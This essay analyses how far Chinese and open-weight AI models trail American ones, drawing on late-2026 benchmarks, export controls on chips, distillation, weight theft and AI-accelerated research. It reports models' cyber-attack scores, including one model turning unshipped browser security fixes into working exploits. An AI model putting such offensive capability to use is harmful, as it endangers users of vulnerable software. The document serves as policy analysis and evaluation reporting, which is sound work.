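Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its parameters 11 days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model up to then. Because of K3, several commentators concluded that the American lead was almost over.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that the model "still trails" the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a press release reported by Fortune (2026), the company said K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own results fit the more modest claim better. On the 35 tests for which it published scores, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

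K3 also did very well in some independent tests. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for coding the parts of a website or program that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In a broader ranking of written answers, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report *China has caught up in frontier AI*, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

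The British and American governments jointly tested whether K3 could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, a benchmark called ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They also had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American score in the first row comes from The Decoder.

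| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so the successful run shows only that K3 can break into small, poorly protected systems.

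The assessment did not convert these scores into months. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, read them as putting K3 about six months behind in cyber ability, and thought China was six to eight months behind overall. The published scores suggest that K3 was at least about three months behind on this kind of work. In CAISI's tests earlier that July, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 84 days before K3 appeared, scored 41% on ExploitBench, well above K3's 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first set of tests and 24% in the second, so the two sets were not identical, but the difference is too small to change the result.

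A model can be weeks behind in front-end coding and months behind in breaking into computers. The joint assessment did not cover writing or ordinary programming, and K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, but the assessment does show that K3 had not caught up in general.

### Newer results, up to December 2026

Estimates from the second half of 2026 show no consistent trend. UK AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The headline refers to Chinese models, but the figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete,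 as measured by the evaluator METR. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two lags from the autumn that are longer than Epoch's general May estimate of four months. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. Both lags are for narrower skills, so they do not show that the overall gap had widened.

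Even Epoch AI's general estimates are hard to compare with each other. In October 2025 Epoch reported a gap of three months, or about seven points on its index, which it likened to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the scores it published in 2026, those two models were less than three points apart. Epoch had evidently recalculated its scale, which may partly explain why its estimate of the gap rose from three months to four.

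Percentages are a worse measure of a lead because they are not lengths of time and they depend on the mix of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 34 points behind on PortBench. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Mozilla had also given 3% in July, but for open models.

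A lag also doesn't show whether the follower's model is good enough to matter. Epoch researchers found in October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. They did this for six releases of the browser. The model is useful to an attacker even though a closed one reached the same level months earlier.

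### Predictions of how long leads would last

Many predictions about AI leads are statements that one side is some number of years ahead. Each can be scored as a forecast that the follower will need that long to match the best model the leader had at the time.

In late 2022 some experts estimated that the United States was three years or more ahead of China, according to Chow. The longest gap Epoch has measured since then is 14 months. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that the American lead was probably two or three years. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, and that December DeepSeek released V3, which matched it on DeepSeek's own tests. Schmidt had already changed his mind by November, when he told a Harvard audience that recent Chinese models had surprised him because he had expected restrictions on chips to hold China back.

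| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error in months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Chow | Late 2022 | American lead of 3 years or more | 14 months at the longest | −22 or worse | at most 0.39 |
| Schmidt | May 2024 | American lead of 2 to 3 years | V3 after 7.5 months | −17 to −29 | 0.31 to 0.21 |
| Doubleword | June 2026 | Open models level by 3 December 2026 | Still behind | positive, still growing | above 1 |

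Schmidt's prediction was wrong even if DeepSeek's tests are unreliable. If China had taken Epoch's maximum of 14 months to match GPT-4o, his shorter figure would still have been ten months too long.

The third forecast erred in the other direction. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to past gaps between open and closed models and extended it until the gap reached zero. The article was partly a joke, and it also showed that other benchmarks gave different answers. When the predicted date passed, the best open models were still behind. A straight line was a doubtful guide because, extended past zero, it predicts that open models will pull further ahead every month.

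*We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a Google engineer's memo that leaked in May 2023, argued that neither company had a lasting advantage because open-source developers were improving so quickly. It didn't predict when that advantage would end. Open models matched GPT-4 14 months after the leak. That was much too late for anyone who took the memo to mean that OpenAI's advantage would vanish that summer, but it supports the broader reading that no company could keep a given level of ability to itself for long.

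Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that open-source developers would find it much harder to compete because companies had stopped publishing their best ideas. Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining how it had trained the model. The training method was the kind of secret he had in mind, yet DeepSeek matched the model in a little over four months. His prediction has so far been wrong about public models, but he might still be right about internal ones, where he expected the most important secrets to be.

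Leads between American companies can be shorter still. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at most 22 days later. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on UK AISI's hardest set of cyber tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. By that measure, a forecast of a six-month lead for Anthropic would have been more than five months too long. Mythos Preview still led on ExploitBench, where CAISI scored it at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 41%.

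Open-weight models were further behind. If the lag of four to seven months reported by UK AISI had held, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. UK AISI had warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. GLM-5.3 was available by late August, and Epoch put it six to seven months behind the frontier. If Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model had only reached the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

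Two forecasts from 2026 are still open. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) said in April that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, so that forecast cannot be scored before April 2028. It quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), who thought the gap might be widening. Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Bloomberg Intelligence credited with helping to narrow the gap. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That would be longer than Epoch's average since 2023, but China has already recovered once from a considerably longer lag.

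## Which causes of past monopolies apply to AI

Past monopolies that lasted a long time did so mostly because followers started late or because the products were hard to manufacture. AI followers don't start late. Nobody began a serious copy until about 19 years into the stealth monopoly, whereas OpenAI's rivals have been chasing its models for years and can try a new one on the day it comes out. How long an AI lead lasts therefore depends on how hard it is to catch up, which depends on what followers can steal, copy, read, buy or work out for themselves.

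### Stealing a working copy

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, which are stored in a computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model at full ability without repeating the training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and takes about six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The Gillis say that Chinese hackers took about 18 times as much data from the Pentagon, and that this did not enable China to build an equivalent of the F-22.

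An AI model can be copied as a file, which takes no skill and produces no defects. The atomic spies had nothing comparable to pass on. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviets needed almost four years to make the plutonium and test a copy. The Nene jet engine is a closer parallel because Britain supplied working engines, but Soviet factories still had to find a substitute for the alloy in the turbine blades.

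Theft would therefore end a monopoly on a particular model almost at once. It would do less to reduce the leader's advantage, because the weights do not include the training data, the training programs or the lessons of failed experiments. A thief who only ran the stolen model would be behind again after the leader's next release. This would change if the model were good enough to do AI research by itself, since the thief could then use it to do the same research as the leader. Even then, the thief would need a great many chips to run enough copies of it.

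### Distillation

According to CFR, the White House also accused Moonshot in July 2026 of training Kimi K3 with banned American chips in Thailand and with data it had illicitly obtained from American AI companies.

Companies obtain such data by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A follower sends the leader's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chris McGuire, who explained the method in the CFR interview, says it reproduces a significant part, but not all, of an expensive training process at almost no cost. American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and their terms of service forbid others to distil their models.

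McGuire's evidence against Moonshot includes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This is weak evidence, because a model could pick up the name from Claude-written text on the web. McGuire also reports close similarities between K3's language and Claude Fable's, which are somewhat better evidence.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers, has no close parallel among nuclear bombs. Soviet scientists studied the fallout from American two-stage hydrogen bombs and still thought the bombs resembled their own Sloika. Engineers can learn a modern turbine blade's shape and alloy by examining it, but not how the foundry made it. Every answer from a language model shows some of its skill, and the answers are good training material. The company can close suspicious accounts, but withholding answers from rivals risks withholding them from customers too.

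A follower can only distil a model it can query, so the copying starts when the leader releases the model or gives outsiders access. Distillation can therefore keep a follower within a few months of the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake it. It also gives leaders a reason to keep their best models private for longer. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely. He would rather deny Chinese companies the American chips they need for the rest of the training and for serving customers.

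### Published methods and published models

Published science did not reliably shorten the earlier monopolies, because the theory was seldom the hard part. In AI, a company can publish the product itself. No country ever offered working atomic bombs to every government, but Moonshot did something similar with K3 when it posted the weights for anyone to download. American developers could download them too, so open release can also help a leader learn from a follower.

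K3 is still not easy to use, even though it has been published. It is too large for an ordinary desktop computer, and according to McGuire, almost all the chips that can run it come from American companies.

The leading AI companies are publishing less about their methods than OpenAI did about GPT-3. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

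A redaction can reveal information, as happened in 1945 when American censors deleted the sentence about reactor poisoning from the Smyth Report. METR had a similar problem because it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Secrecy of this kind lengthens a lead only if rivals would not find the same methods themselves. It did little to stop DeepSeek from matching o1-preview, but o1 was publicly available, so DeepSeek could see that long reasoning worked and how well. Rivals would not have that evidence for a method that a company uses only on unreleased models.

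### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are the scarce physical input for AI, as uranium was for the bomb. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of chips in one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye identified the buildings' cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much electrical power those units could support, and used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the data centre has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

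That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its main chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Overall, Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They predict that Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

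General Groves also thought he controlled the supply of a physical input, but the Soviets found plenty of uranium in their own occupation zone. Advanced chips are more like turbofan engines than uranium, because they depend on manufacturing skill that takes decades to build up. Chinese manufacturers need lithography machines to print denser circuits, but American controls restrict sales of these machines to China, and Somala and Bye expect that China probably won't have its own until after 2030.

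Huawei's weaker chips are something like the poor ore that the Soviets were willing to mine. China has abundant electricity, and Huawei plans to connect 8,192 of these chips into a single system, although chips that are far apart will communicate more slowly. Memory is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind AI chips need, at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

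Uranium had to be in the Soviet Union to be useful there, whereas a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that rented foreign computing power would give China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the estimate for Horinger, and probably more than Huawei's total production for 2026, if each of its 1.5 million chips equals half an H100.

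The American government issued a rule restricting this rental market on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there.

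Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, less than 1% of Horinger. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned users.

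*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If each new model were still as close to the frontier on its release day, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to its average lag. The effect would be larger if fewer chips also made each model worse, and smaller if Moonshot found other chips, as the Soviets found other uranium.

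American policy could also shrink the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. There is a precedent in 1946, when Attlee's government traded part of Britain's lead for timber. A forecast based only on Huawei's factories would not account for such a decision.

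The November rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which dated from a January 2025 regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce. The control on weights was similar to the restrictions that American officials spent the 1990s trying to impose on encryption software, which anyone could copy. The government has kept its control on chips, which is more promising because chips cannot be sent electronically.

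### The falling cost of matching an old model

A follower with fewer chips can eventually match an old model because better methods keep reducing the compute required. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.

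If a follower has 1/R of the compute that the leader used, it has to wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of R. With a halving time of T months, this takes

months = T × log₂(R)

For a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, the requirement has to halve twice, which takes 16 months at the central estimate.

| Follower's compute | Wait at 8 months per halving | Wait at 5 to 14 months per halving |
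|---|---|---|
| Half of the leader's | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 10 to 28 months |
| One 14th (Horinger against Colossus 2) | 30 months | 19 to 53 months |
| One 25th (Huawei's output against Nvidia's) | 37 months | 23 to 65 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, far less than the last two rows suggest. Falling costs alone would produce a seven-month lag only if Chinese developers had about 55% as much compute for a training run as their American rivals. Rented chips explain some of the difference, and distillation probably does too. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the number of chips they own overstates the compute that goes into any one model.

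The calculation assumes that followers learn the better methods. If a leader discovers a cheaper way to train models and hides it, only the leader's costs fall until others rediscover the method. Leaders also spend their savings on stronger models. Falling costs therefore limit how long a monopoly on a given level of ability can last, but they don't bring followers up to the frontier.

Uranium did not become cheaper in this way during the four-year atomic monopoly. The Soviets could improve their mines and factories, but a bomb of the American design needed as much plutonium in 1949 as in 1945.

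### Using AI to rediscover a secret

Some widely used American standards for digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, a kind of equation. The NSA had generated several of the curves from unexplained numbers called seeds. The origin of the seeds puzzled cryptographers for decades, and some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to hide a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says human investigators had been following a story that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the real origin in under half an hour.

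The NSA chose the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The seed of the most popular curve, P-256, was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the solution three years earlier, wrote his own program to check the answer (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). He concludes that the NSA had too little freedom in choosing the seeds to aim for a rare weak curve.

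No one has explained why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that seem to qualify. The solution also came too late to be of much practical use, because these curves are due to be replaced by signatures that resist quantum computers.

The result shows that AI can succeed where years of human searching failed, but secrets about training AI are harder to recover. Anyone who guessed the right generator could test the guess with very little computation, because two years contain only about 63 million possible starting seconds and the correct one reproduces the published seeds exactly. A follower that guesses how a rival trained its model has nothing like those seeds to check against, so it has to train a model and see how good it is, which takes chips and time.

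AI is therefore most likely to speed up rediscovery when followers can test ideas with few resources. It would probably have sped up the rediscovery of RSA, because a mathematician could check the method with pencil and paper. If a method works only in very large models, a follower with few chips might get hundreds of good suggestions from an AI but be able to test only a handful.

### Could a lead grow by itself?

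None of the five earlier technologies did much to help its owner invent the next technology. The closest exception is the atomic bomb, which served as the trigger for the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviets had an atomic bomb by 1949. AI can help directly with AI research. If the leader's AI is the best at that research as well as the best product, the leader could improve faster than its followers, and each improvement could speed up the next, so a lead of a few months might become decisive.

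*Decisive Economic Advantage* models a contest between a leader and a follower in AI. The leader's advantage counts as decisive when its income is 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. In the model, the leader may reach that point because better AI speeds up AI research, because widespread use produces data that improves its AI models, or because income from AI pays for more chips.

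Between 40% and 60% of the 4,000 simulations ended in a decisive advantage, and 96% of those involved AI speeding up its own progress. That route took a median of about ten years, although some runs took only three. In 82 runs the leader gained a decisive advantage without self-accelerating AI, mostly by buying more chips. A follower who responded by slowing the leader's research and limiting its growth usually succeeded against the purely economic routes, even after the income gap reached five to one. At the same gap, this response worked only 12% of the time against self-accelerating AI.

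These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions that went into the model, so they are not probabilities, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* says that its results are not calibrated forecasts. The model has only two blocs and leaves out allies, other countries and military power. But it shows that fast copying of models need not prevent a lasting advantage, since the leader may still have far more chips and customers.

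METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

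For AI to double the pace of progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as productive, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, multiplying the work by four only doubles the pace at which methods improve, so researchers need to do between four and nine times as much.

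Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12. Cotra writes that if the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That might not happen, because experiments still need chips, however many ideas the AI has.

There are good reasons to doubt the doubling. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

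Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress that October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one unusually strong model to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

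Followers may gain from the same effect. They can use their own models for research, download open-weight ones that are only months behind, or pay for access to the leader's. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and the leader suddenly doubles its speed. If the follower also doubles its speed, its lag shrinks to three and a half months, because both now cover the same distance in half the time. If the follower does not speed up, the measured lag stays at seven months for the first seven months, while the follower works through levels that the leader passed at the old speed. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month.

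Cotra dates Anthropic's faster pace to the year starting in October 2025. On that timing, a follower that had not sped up would have been nine and a half months behind by October 2026. Epoch AI estimated that month that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber ability. This index is not conclusive, because it covers only one skill and excludes anything the leading companies have not released. But so far the gap between public models fits better with followers having sped up too, or with the leader having sped up by less than METR estimated.
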